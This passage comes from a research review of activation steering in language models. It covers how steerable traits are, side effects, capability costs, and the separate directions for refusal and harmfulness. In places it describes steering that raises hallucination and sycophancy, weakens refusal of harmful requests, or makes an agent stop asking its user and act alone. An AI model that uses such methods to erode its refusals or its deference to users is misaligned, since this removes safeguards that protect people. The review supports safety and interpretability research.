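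Steering increased exaggeration most in both models, by 42.3 points in Qwen3-8B and 45.5 in gpt-oss-20b. The next largest gains in Qwen3-8B were in impoliteness, rigid use of protocols, hallucination and over-identification with the patient, all above 36 points. In gpt-oss-20b, the next three were in playfulness, excessive validation and sycophancy. Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering mainly amplifies departures from the behaviour that training encouraged.

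### How far the labels depend on the measurement

A trait that starts at 92 can gain at most 8 points, so it can't reach the 10-point threshold however well its vector works. "Natural" means that the trait has little room to rise on this scale, but it may still be easy to lower. Zeng and colleagues did not systematically test negative coefficients. This is a serious gap for alignment, because the ability to suppress a model's ethical conduct matters more than the ability to raise it from 90 to 95.

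Averaging over layers can also hide an effect. If a vector raises the score by 40 points at one layer and does nothing at four others, Δ is only 8, and a trait with a low baseline would count as intractable.

Zeng and colleagues could predict most of the steerability labels without running the steering experiments. They used only the model's baseline behaviour and whether it refused to write examples of the trait. Their predictions matched the full procedure for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b. They offer this as a way to save computing time, but it also means that the labels largely reflect how the model behaves by default.

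Some labels don't follow the stated rules. In gpt-oss-20b, "optimistic" is labelled steerable with a baseline of 76.0, and nine labels across the two models are "natural" despite baselines below 70. "Humorous" is also labelled natural in gpt-oss-20b, although steering towards humour lowered its score by 27.4 points. The rule for natural traits sets an upper limit on the gain but no lower limit, so it can miss a vector that has the opposite of its intended effect. Changing the gain threshold to 5 or 15 relabels up to ten traits per model. Zeng and colleagues advise reading the labels as a rough partition.

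The audit also lacks random-vector controls. A strong push in any direction may disturb a model enough to make it ruder or less accurate. If a random vector of the same length raised the hallucination score by 20 points, only about half of Qwen3-8B's 38.6-point gain would be due to the "hallucinating" direction. The labels don't account for coherence either, and measuring it would help reveal such damage.

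Sampling error is probably a smaller problem. For the 22 traits with complete records, scores within one setting had an average standard deviation of 15 points, and each mean score came from about 200 answers. If the answers were independent, the standard error would be about one point. Bias from gpt-oss-20b grading its own answers is harder to rule out. The results that hold in both models, such as those for agentic traits, are more trustworthy than the differences between the models.

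### Steering two traits at once

An operator may want to steer two traits at once, for example to make a model both cheerful and concise, or both less sycophantic and less blunt. Zeng and colleagues tested all 171 pairs of the 19 generic traits in Qwen3-8B by adding both traits' steering vectors at layer 20, each with a coefficient of 2.5. They compared each trait's score with the highest score it had reached when steered alone.

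Sixty-four pairs were constructive, meaning both traits scored at least 50 and neither fell by more than 20 points. Another 67 were dominant, meaning one trait scored at least 50 while the other fell by more than 20, and 40 were destructive, meaning both fell by more than 20.

| Types of trait in the pair | Pairs | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive | Mean of the two scores added together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
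| Both natural | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 171.5 |
| One natural, one steerable | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 | 118.9 |
| Both steerable | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 | 71.0 |

Zeng and colleagues call natural traits anchors because no pair that included one was destructive. But a natural trait scores near the top of the scale even without its vector, so it is not surprising that these pairs kept at least one high score.

The destructive pairs are more puzzling. One of them was "evil" and "angry", although an evil character could easily be angry. On average, the vectors in destructive pairs pointed in more similar directions (a cosine similarity of 0.24) than those in constructive pairs (0.13), even though one would expect similar vectors to reinforce each other.

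The total push may simply have been too strong. If two vectors have length 1 and cosine similarity c, adding both with a coefficient of 2.5 gives a push of length

2.5 √(2 + 2c).

For c = 0.24, this is about 3.9, 57 per cent more than for one vector. The model may then have produced damaged text that showed neither trait. Zeng and colleagues could have tested this by halving both coefficients, but they ran the pairs only at full strength.

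### Traits, roles and facts

Steering too strongly can weaken the target trait, even when only one trait is steered. In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B towards 50 behaviours with coefficients from 1 to 20. As the coefficient rose, trait scores usually increased, peaked and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. In the case they plot, a vegan persona, vectors built from more examples could be used with larger coefficients before the text broke down.

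The behaviours ranged from typing double spaces to imitating Marie Curie. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100. The table compares steering a model with prompting the same model to play a given role.

| Category | Examples | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion, neuroticism | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment | Deception, sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | Pirate, athlete | 67.1 | 88.7 |
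| Public figures | Alan Turing, Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Among formatting traits, steering worked for double spacing but was often worse than prompting at producing capital letters. Steering had one of its largest advantages, more than 60 points, on hallucination.

Bas and Novak favour the explanation in the title of an earlier version of their paper, *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*. They think a vector can change a disposition the model already has, but can't supply the biographical knowledge needed to play Marie Curie. This is plausible, though they did not test it directly. They could have put the facts of Curie's life in the prompt and checked whether the steered model then played her better.

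When Bas and Novak varied the coefficient, persona archetypes and formatting reached the highest peak scores, while personality traits and misalignment peaked lower. This reverses much of the ranking in the table and also complicates the explanation. Public figures did worst in both comparisons, so the finding that it is hard to steer towards a particular person is firmer. Bas and Novak steered only layer 15, and another layer might work better for some categories.

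Steering produced high trait scores, but its answers were much less relevant and coherent than those from prompting. Averaged over all the behaviours, relevance was 44.0 with steering and about 80 with prompting, and coherence was 49.3 compared with about 88. A score of 90.8 for personality is much less impressive if many of the answers ignore the question. Bas and Novak also compare steering with prompting rather than with the unsteered model, so some of that score may be the model's ordinary agreeableness or conscientiousness.

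### Behaviour gained and capability lost

An operator needs to know how strongly they can steer a trait before the model performs noticeably worse. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tests whether a chosen limit on lost accuracy still holds on new questions. Raj calls the strongest effects possible within such limits the behaviour–capability frontier.

Raj applied contrastive activation addition to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The seven behaviours included sycophancy, refusal, hallucination and corrigibility, which is willingness to accept correction. Each question had two possible answers, and the behaviour score B was the average probability of the answer that matched the behaviour. He steered every behaviour both up and down, which gives 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction. The procedure for each was as follows:

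1. Choose the layer where steering has the largest combined effect in both directions.
2. At that layer, try coefficients between −2 and 2 and measure accuracy on three benchmarks, which cover academic knowledge (MMLU), school science (ARC-Challenge) and common sense (HellaSwag).
3. Reject any coefficient that might lower accuracy on a benchmark by more than the permitted loss ε. From the rest, take the one that changes the behaviour most.
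4. Fix the layer and coefficient, and test them on new questions.

Step 3 amounts to maximising

d [B(α) − B(0)], subject to minₖ Lₖ(α) ≥ −ε.

Here d is +1 for steering up and −1 for steering down, and Lₖ is the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in accuracy on benchmark k. If no nonzero coefficient qualifies, the procedure returns zero, which leaves the model unsteered.

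| Permitted loss of accuracy | Combinations with a non-zero coefficient | Passed both tests on new questions | Share of non-zero settings | Share of all 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

At the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour on new questions, but only 9 stayed within the permitted loss. A setting can fail even if the model didn't get worse. Suppose steering changes 5 per cent of 1,500 answers, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong. Overall accuracy is unchanged, but the confidence interval extends to about −1.1 points, so the setting fails. Raj acknowledges that the strictest limit is sensitive to this uncertainty.

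The effects were modest but reliable. On new questions, steering moved the average probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points, almost the same as on the questions used to choose the settings. Raj also ran three controls missing from the 53-trait audit: random vectors of equal length, vectors from examples with shuffled labels, and random vectors that disturbed unrelated answers by the same amount. All three had average effects close to zero, which is good evidence that the direction matters as well as the size of the push.

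It is less clear that the results carry over to free text. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did not know how each answer had been produced, rated answers to 24 prompts per behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4:

| Behaviour | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Sycophancy was the only trait that rose with steering toward it and fell with steering away from it. Hallucination rose slightly whichever way Raj steered, as expected if any disturbance makes the model less accurate. Random-vector controls are therefore especially important for the large increases in hallucination that Zeng's and Bas's groups found in free text. In a few cases, all in Llama-3.1-8B, the steered model never finished its answer, which wouldn't show up with two-option questions.

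The capability limit protects only the benchmarks it includes. With the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.2 points on average. But the test used only 64 problems, and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 combinations.

### Variation between inputs

An average gain can hide questions on which steering backfires. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to examine this across a wide range of behaviours. They used 40 sets of two-option questions and two models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Their measure was the difference between the model's logits for the two options, which are the raw scores it gives each possible next token before converting them into probabilities:

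m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻).

Here y⁺ is the option that shows the behaviour. They steered with seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5, plotted m against the multiplier and fitted a straight line, whose slope is their steerability score. If half the questions have a slope of 3 and half a slope of −1, the average is 1, which looks like moderate success even though steering has the opposite effect on half the questions.

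Tan and colleagues call such questions "anti-steerable", and they made up almost half of several datasets. Part of the variation came from irrelevant features of the questions. For some behaviours, steering worked better when the matching answer was option A, and for others when it was option B. Balancing the examples used to build the vectors between A and B did not remove the problem.

Tan and colleagues found that steerability depended more on the behaviour than on the model, as largely the same datasets were easy or hard to steer in both models they tested. Vectors usually still worked when instructions were added to the prompt, though less well on average. They worked better when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without those instructions. This is awkward for alignment, because operators may need steering most when a model behaves differently from usual.

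Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause using 36 of these datasets and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering moved the score in the wrong direction on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3 to 50 per cent across datasets. A vector with no consistent effect would be expected to produce a figure of 50 per cent. A question counts even if its score falls only slightly, so many of these failures may not have changed the model's answer.

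Changing the prompts used to extract the vectors made little difference to performance. However, two properties of the examples did predict it. The first is how consistently the individual differences between positive and negative activations point in the same direction as the steering vector. The second is how well the two groups separate along that direction:

d′ = (μ⁺ − μ⁻)/σ.

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the group averages and σ is the typical spread within a group. Steering was stronger and more reliable when both measures were high. Braun and colleagues infer that a vector fails when the model doesn't represent the behaviour as one coherent direction.

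Bas and Novak, by contrast, found no relationship between separation and trait scores across their 50 behaviours (a correlation of −0.05). But they measured separation as the difference between averages, without dividing by the spread. This can rank behaviours differently from d′, since a difference of 4 with a spread of 4 gives a d′ of 1, while a difference of 2 with a spread of 0.5 gives a d′ of 4. They also measured the final level of the trait in free text, whereas Braun and colleagues measured the change in two-option answers. The two results are therefore compatible, although nobody has yet shown that d′ predicts steering success in free text.

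### Predicting whether an attempt will succeed

Because success varies so much, it would help to spot a failing attempt before the model finishes its answer. For *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered answers with three models of up to about 3 billion parameters. They combined 150 concepts, such as emojis, a sceptical tone or a lawyer persona, with 50 prompts and many steering strengths. A judge model marked each answer as under-steered if the concept was missing, over-steered if the answer no longer made sense, and successful otherwise.

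They left out prompt and concept pairs where the unsteered answer already showed the concept. This avoids crediting steering with default behaviour, but it also excludes the natural traits that Zeng's group found. With difference-of-means vectors, 16 to 22 per cent of answers succeeded, depending on the model. These figures average over all steering strengths, many of them far too weak or too strong, so a well-chosen strength would do better. Steering succeeded about half as often for formatting concepts as for tones and personas.

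To predict the outcome, Fan and colleagues let the steered model write a few tokens, then ran the same tokens through the model without steering and compared the internal states at several layers. The comparison shows how far the effect of steering has spread and whether the model's state is still moving in the intended direction. They trained an ensemble of decision trees on these differences, along with the steering strength and the length of the vector.

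For difference-of-means vectors, the predictor had a macro-F1 score of about 0.8 out of 1 on concepts it had seen in training and about 0.7 on new ones. Macro-F1 combines the share of predictions that were right with the share of actual cases the predictor found, weighting the three outcomes equally. The predictor was best at identifying over-steering and often misclassified successful steering as under-steering. The first two tokens supplied more than three quarters of the useful information.

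Much of this information may come from the steering strength and vector length, which alone scored 0.78 on familiar concepts in the Llama model, compared with 0.80 for the full predictor. The gap was wider on new concepts (0.64 and 0.72), so the internal states do add some information that carries over to them.

The predictor is useful for choosing a strength. When Fan and colleagues tried up to 20 strengths in the order ranked by the predictor, they found a successful one about 98 per cent as often as an exhaustive search did, while generating about 11 per cent as many tokens. But the method requires a steering vector and the start of an answer generated with it, so it can't be used to predict from a trait's description alone whether the trait can be steered.

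### What a steerability measure must include

Slopes and average gains depend on which steering strengths researchers test, and both shrink as a trait approaches the top of its scale. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) therefore argues for comparing the strengths needed for the same effect. If a vector needs twice the coefficient in agent tasks to have the same effect as in chat, and the two response curves otherwise have the same shape, that factor of two holds at every level of the trait. The ratio between the gains, however, changes with the coefficient and approaches 1 near the top of the scale.

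A useful measure would also need the following:

- the unsteered score and the effect of steering in both directions, because a trait with no room to rise may be easy to suppress
- results for several strengths, because the highest may be past the peak
- the share of inputs that move the wrong way
- the effect of random vectors of the same length
- coherence, capabilities and unintended changes in other behaviours, which *SteeringControl* (2025) calls "entanglement"
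- a test on new questions after fixing the layer and strength.

Researchers can also score either the probabilities of fixed answers or free text. Pres and colleagues, whose work *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* summarises, recommend probabilities, along with meaningful baselines and a common scale for different behaviours. Under these conditions, they found contrastive activation addition less effective than earlier reports suggested. Probabilities can reveal small changes that don't appear in the text, but they can't show whether the model stays on topic or finishes its answer, so a good test needs both kinds of score. Raj comes closest to meeting these requirements, although his free-text test covered only three behaviours and he didn't check the judge's scores against human ratings.

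## What else changes when one trait is steered?

Steering a model towards one trait usually changes others. Making a model more agreeable, for example, may also make it more talkative, less anxious or quicker to accept a false claim. Overlap between the steering vectors for different traits doesn't fully explain these side effects, because large ones remained when researchers removed the overlap between personality vectors.

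### How one vector can move two traits

Suppose that v is the unit vector for agreeableness, u is the unit vector for extraversion, and their cosine similarity is 0.3. Adding 2 units of v moves the activation's projection on u by

2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

An operator could avoid this by steering with v − 0.3u, which is perpendicular to u. Adding this vector still moves the activation 0.91 units along v, so the correction seems to reduce the intended effect only slightly.

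A shift of 0.6 may change the extraversion score by a different amount, or not at all. The layers after the steered one are nonlinear, so a small shift may have no effect while a slightly larger one has a large effect. The answers may also already have the maximum extraversion score. And because u is only a difference between averages, the later layers may respond to a different direction, in which case even a vector perpendicular to u could make the model more outgoing.

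Side effects can also come from the extraction examples, because any differences between them besides the intended trait end up in the vector. They can come from the scoring too. A judge model may give higher scores on two traits because of one warm greeting, even though the steered model changed in only one way.

### One axis of agency

In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) tried to control five traits of an AI agent separately: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk-taking and deference to the user. The agent ran on Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. For each trait, Yap trained a probe on the features of a sparse autoencoder and converted the probe's weights into a steering vector.

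The agent then worked through 50 scenarios in which it could search the web, run code, read and write files, or ask the user a question. Yap ran each scenario once without steering and once under each of 35 steered conditions, or 1,800 runs in total. Without steering, 78 per cent of the agent's tool calls were questions to the user. Steering with the autonomy vector at strength 2 cut these questions from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10.

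The table gives the effect of each vector as Cohen's d, which is the difference between the steered and unsteered averages divided by the standard deviation. A value of 1 is a large effect.

| Vector added | Autonomy | Tool use | Persistence | Risk-taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | −0.52 | 0.47 |
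| Risk-taking | 1.29 | 0.26 | −0.49 | 0.40 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

Every vector raised autonomy, and none had its largest effect on the trait it was meant to control. Yap concludes that the vectors act on one agency axis, running from deferring to the user to acting alone, rather than on five separate traits. The vectors differed more in the kind of action they produced. With the autonomy vector, 48 per cent of tool calls ran code, while with the tool-use vector at strength 3, 88 per cent were web searches.

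Part of this pattern comes from the scoring. Yap counted a run as autonomous if the agent asked the user nothing and as deferential if it asked anything, so the deference scores (not shown) are the autonomy scores with the sign reversed. An agent that stops using tools altogether also counts as autonomous. According to Yap, the persistence and risk-taking vectors mostly suppressed questions without replacing them with other actions. Their identical autonomy scores of 1.29 may mean only that the agent had stopped asking. The tool-use and risk-taking scores come from separate counts and rose with all five vectors, which is better evidence of a common axis.

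Another odd result is that adding the deference vector made the agent less deferential. Perhaps strong steering in almost any direction disrupts the agent's habit of asking the user. Yap could have tested this with random vectors of the same length, but didn't include them.

The five vectors were nearly perpendicular, with no cosine similarity above 0.086. But most came from different layers, and cosines across layers are hard to interpret. The one pair from the same layer, tool use and risk-taking, had a cosine of −0.065, yet both vectors raised autonomy. Applying the autonomy vector only while the agent was writing had no measurable effect, which suggests whether the agent asks or acts depends largely on how the model processes the prompt.

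Perpendicular vectors can have the same effect if later layers respond to a direction that lies between them. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but adding either one moves an activation partly in the direction (1, 1). If movement in that direction makes the model ask fewer questions, both vectors will have that effect.

### The dispute over the Big Five

Psychologists often describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Two groups steered language models along these traits and reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether the traits are independent.

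Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, used the persona-vector pipeline to extract ten vectors from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one for each end of five traits. They describe the vectors as approximately orthogonal, apart from opposites such as "outgoing" and "solitary" and a few other pairs, such as "nervous" and "careless". They tested combinations of vectors by having the steered model respond to scenarios based on a 44-item personality questionnaire. Adding "outgoing" and "compassionate" raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting "compassionate" from "outgoing" kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness.

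Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, steered Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B, and scored all five traits each time. They took the difference between steering up and steering down, on a judge's scale from 1 to 5. In Llama, the openness vector changed openness by 3.1 points and neuroticism by −3.5. They then made the five vectors exactly perpendicular and repeated the test, with these results for Llama:

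| Trait scored | Openness vector | Conscientiousness vector | Extraversion vector | Agreeableness vector | Neuroticism vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2.90 | 1.44 | 1.88 | 2.89 | −1.38 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.90 | 2.89 | −0.38 | 2.78 | −2.50 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | −1.11 | 3.00 | 2.44 | −1.63 |
| Agreeableness | 2.70 | 2.56 | 1.25 | 3.67 | −3.13 |
| Neuroticism | −3.00 | −2.00 | −2.50 | −3.11 | 3.25 |

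Even after the correction, the openness vector changed extraversion and neuroticism slightly more than it changed openness. This may be because the corrected vectors kept 83 to 94 per cent of their original signal, including whatever affected other traits.

The two groups used different models and obtained their vectors differently. Feng and colleagues compared a model's answers to the same questions under opposite instructions and used a single layer. Bhandari and colleagues used texts labelled high or low on each trait and combined the directions from many layers. If the texts labelled as agreeable also tended to be calm and conscientious, those vectors would reflect that correlation.

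The measurements also differ. *PERSONA*'s addition test checks whether the intended traits rise, which would also happen if both vectors moved the model along one shared axis. In the table above, the extraversion vector raises agreeableness on its own. The unsteered model in the test also already scored 90.8 out of 100 for compassion, 93.5 for dependability and 96.1 for calmness, so side effects that raise these scores had little room to appear. Bhandari and colleagues compared steering up with steering down, which reveals side effects that a ceiling would hide.

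The subtraction test is harder to explain away. If the effects in the table were additive, subtracting the agreeableness vector from the extraversion vector would lower agreeableness by 2.42 points but raise extraversion by only 0.56. Feng and colleagues found that extraversion stayed high, so their two vectors seem more separable than those in the table. Scoring both sets of vectors on all five traits in the same model would show how much of the disagreement comes from the vectors and how much from measurement.

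Some dependence between traits may be correct. As Yap notes, the Big Five are correlated in people, and some psychologists extract a single general factor from them. Bhandari and colleagues think models learn these correlations from their training text. A judge model may have learned them too, and so may score a pleasant answer as more open, conscientious and emotionally stable than its content warrants.

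### Directions for combinations of traits

Researchers can extract one vector for a combination of traits instead of adding two vectors. Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*) did this for pairs drawn from eight tendencies in Carl Jung's theory of personality, such as introverted thinking and extroverted intuition. They had models play more than 2,100 fictional characters and answer a questionnaire in character. For a single tendency, they subtracted the average activations for the ten lowest-scoring characters from the average for the ten highest-scoring. For a pair, they ranked the characters by the sum of the two scores and did the same.

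They then asked how much of the joint direction u₁₂ they could rebuild from the single directions u₁ and u₂, by choosing weights that minimise the length of the remainder:

r = u₁₂ − w₁u₁ − w₂u₂.

The joint direction has length 1, so a remainder of 0 would mean a perfect reconstruction.

| Single directions used | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The matching pair | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
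| An unrelated pair | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.38 |

These are averages over 12 combinations. A remainder of 0.38 means the joint direction lies about 22 degrees from the plane of the two single directions, so adding vectors is a fair approximation but misses part of the combined direction. The match may be overstated, because some characters probably rank near the top both for the pair and for one of its members, so the directions share examples. In Gemma, half of the joint directions were nearly identical to one of the single directions.

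The study doesn't establish whether the missing part affects behaviour. Zai and colleagues showed that one joint vector changed both of its target scores in Llama, but they didn't compare this with steering by the weighted sum. They also relied on the model's own questionnaire answers, and they acknowledge that Jung's scheme is controversial and hasn't been validated as the Big Five has.

### Side effects on safety

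Personality scores are a fairly mild place for side effects to appear. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, a later version of *SteeringControl*, looked for them across nine areas of safety, using 18 datasets, five steering methods and three main models. They steered refusal, hallucination and bias, and after each intervention tested everything else. They measured success as the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved. A rise from 60 to 80 per cent counts as 0.5, because it closes half the gap to 100. Their measure of side effects is

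entanglement = √((1/n) Σ (y′ − y)²),

where y and y′ are the scores on one of the n other datasets before and after steering. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling. If two of four scores rise and fall by 10 points and the others stay the same, entanglement is about 7 points, although the average change is zero.

Social behaviour was the most vulnerable area, with scores worsening by up to 76 per cent. This area includes sycophancy, favouring particular brands and needlessly prolonging conversations. Steering against hallucination also shifted models' agreement with political statements, with changes ranging from 25 per cent towards the right to 28 per cent towards the left. Reasoning barely changed, with average entanglement below 2 per cent.

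Reasoning may have stayed stable partly because Siu and colleagues rejected any setting that changed the model's next-word predictions on ordinary prompts by more than a fixed amount. Steering personality can also affect performance. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) compares models steered towards each end of each Big Five trait and reports better results with high than with low openness on seven of eight benchmarks.

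Two vectors for the same goal can have different side effects. Of two methods for reducing invented facts in Llama-3.1-8B, one made a related fault, contradicting text in the prompt, less common, and the other made it more common. A developer therefore can't predict side effects from the goal alone and has to test the particular vector and model. Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as a cause, but their experiments don't test this hypothesis.

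### Forecasting side effects

Testing every steering vector on every behaviour requires sampling and scoring many answers. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) did this for 67 behaviours in three models to find out whether developers could predict the results instead. The behaviours ranged from concision and thoroughness to detecting harmful intent. The researchers steered each behaviour at five strengths on 96 prompts and sampled four answers each time, producing about 128,000 answers per model. A judge model scored every answer for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers measured the effect of steering one behaviour on another as the slope of the second behaviour's score against the steering strength.

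Between 33 and 50 per cent of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the usable range of strengths, while random vectors changed scores by about 0.007. One pattern, in which answers became more elaborate or more terse, accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation. Answer length explained at most 19 per cent of the effects. As in Yap's agent, many vectors seem to change the model's behaviour in a few common ways.

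Many effects also ran in only one direction. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26 per cent had opposite signs. Cosine similarity can't predict these asymmetries because it is the same whichever vector comes first. Similarity between vectors explained at most 23 per cent of the variation in side effects. Steering towards a harmless aim, such as a particular output style, can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests, and Ong and colleagues found that a low cosine with the refusal direction was no evidence of safety.

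Their own forecast treats the steered behaviour i and the affected behaviour j differently:

forecast = (W vᵢ) · rⱼ.

Here vᵢ is the steering vector, and the matrix W estimates how a change at the steered layer will look a few layers later. The probe rⱼ measures behaviour j at that later layer. Ong and colleagues fitted W and the probes to unsteered answers only.

The signs can differ, as in this small example, which leaves out W. The steering vectors are (1, 0) for A and (0.3, 0.95) for B, which again have a cosine of about 0.3, and the probes are (1, −0.5) for A and (0.2, 1) for B. Steering A changes the reading for B by 0.2, but steering B changes the reading for A by 0.3 − 0.475, or about −0.18. Each vector still raises its own behaviour by about 1.

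The method correctly predicted the sign of 68 to 78 per cent of the side effects in the tenth it expected to be largest, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common sign. It was much less accurate at ranking all the effects of a vector, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.39. Knowing which behaviours tend to change whatever trait is steered was a better guide to the size of an effect than the method was. The judge's errors also carry over into the forecasts, and human raters reproduced the judge's ordering on only four of 15 main behaviours. Developers could use such forecasts to choose what to test first, but they would still need to run the tests.

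### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to orthogonalise the vectors, or make them perpendicular. When Bhandari and colleagues tried this, most of the side effects remained and the text became less fluent. With the extraversion vector, fluency fell from 4.9 to 3.8 out of 5 when steering up and from 4.3 to 3.6 when steering down, although the higher figures come from the group's earlier study. When they corrected the vectors one after another instead of all together, the result depended on the order. In Llama, steering towards conscientiousness with vectors corrected this way lowered it by 3 points.

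Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, attribute interference between steering vectors to how the vectors are trained. Once one vector has shifted the activations, a second vector applied at a later layer acts on activations unlike those it was trained on. They therefore train each new probe on a mixture of ordinary activations and activations already shifted by the earlier vectors. In Llama-3-8B, this let them raise extraversion and neuroticism while lowering agreeableness, whereas separately trained vectors made the text incoherent before the traits had changed much. The failure of separately trained vectors contrasts with *PERSONA*, where simple addition at one layer worked, and with the mixed results that Zeng and colleagues got from their 171 trait pairs.

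Sequential training has to follow a fixed order, and changing an early vector probably means retraining all the later ones. Hoppe and colleagues also had to find a safe range of strengths for each trait. Their loose limits allowed perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is, to rise by almost half. They capped answers at 20 tokens, so they would have missed problems that develop in longer answers.

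Another approach, tested by Siu and colleagues, is to steer only when the similarity between a prompt's activations and a reference vector passes a threshold. For refusal and hallucination, this usually worked at least as well as unrestricted steering, and had fewer side effects. With neither this condition nor the filter on next-word predictions, entanglement often more than doubled. But the condition worked badly for bias, because the test prompts resembled ordinary ones and the system steered when it shouldn't have. Conditional steering also can't prevent side effects on prompts that meet the condition. In Llama-3.1-8B, using it against hallucination still made the model much more biased and worse at moral judgements.

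Feng and colleagues adjust the steering at each turn of a conversation. The model predicts a coefficient for each trait from the context, and the system adds the vectors whose coefficients are large enough. Accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test changed by at most one percentage point. This is weak evidence about the side effects of steering, because the predicted coefficients on that test were close to zero. The method also requires an extra pass through the model before every answer.

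## Where in a model does a trait reside?

Side effects might be easier to avoid if researchers knew which parts of a model produce each trait. They have tried hardest to locate refusal, and have traced it to a direction in the residual stream, a few attention heads, MLP weights and a narrow band of layers. Much of this variety arises because the methods test different kinds of dependence. Writing a harmful answer seems to be a separate ability from recognising or refusing a harmful request. It depends on a tiny share of the weights, but these are scattered across many layers.

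### What each method tests

Suppose a model refuses to help a user forge a prescription. Researchers can look for the source of the refusal in four main ways:

- In probing, they check whether a classifier can tell harmful requests from harmless ones by a component's activations.
- In activation patching, they run the model on the harmful request and on a similar harmless one, then copy a component's activation from one run into the other. If the output changes, the activation affects the behaviour.
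- In attribution and pruning, they estimate how much each weight contributes, set the highest-ranked weights to zero and check whether the behaviour weakens. If it does, the model needed those weights.
- In weight transplantation, they copy some weights from a model trained to refuse into a matching model without that training. If the second model starts to refuse, those weights can carry the behaviour over.

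Probing gives the weakest evidence about what produces a behaviour. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, describes an earlier experiment with four models that answered politically sensitive questions in Chinese. Qwen2.5-7B produced propaganda in 94 per cent of cases, while GLM-4-9B gave accurate answers in 88 per cent. Yet probes recognised sensitive questions with 94 to 99 per cent accuracy in all four models, even on categories left out of the probes' training. All four models represented a question's sensitivity, but this didn't determine how they answered. Testing on new categories was essential because probes trained on shuffled labels could also reach 100 per cent accuracy, but fell to chance on unseen categories.

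The layer where steering works best is also a poor guide to where a trait resides. If a vector works best at layer 20, the later layers respond well to having it added there. The model may normally produce the trait somewhere else.

### Separate directions for harmfulness and refusal

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that refusal depended strongly on a single direction in each model they studied. Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Wollschläger and colleagues later argued that refusal depends on a cone containing many such directions. Neither result settles whether the directions represent the harmfulness of a request or the refusal that usually follows.

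Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate harmfulness from refusal in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which is part of the markers the chat format adds after the request.

Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so the two properties are hard to tell apart in ordinary examples. Zhao's group therefore used the models' mistakes. For each activation h, they computed

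s = cos(h, μ₁) − cos(h, μ₂),

where μ₁ is the average activation for harmful requests that the model refused and μ₂ the average for harmless requests that it accepted. A positive s means that h is closer to the refused harmful requests.

At the end of the request, s was mostly positive for harmful requests that the model wrongly accepted and mostly negative for harmless requests that it wrongly refused, so the activations there tracked harmfulness. At the end of the prompt, the pattern reversed and the activations tracked refusal, although in Llama 2 this happened only in the later layers. A model that refuses to explain how to "kill the lights" in a room may therefore still represent the request as harmless.

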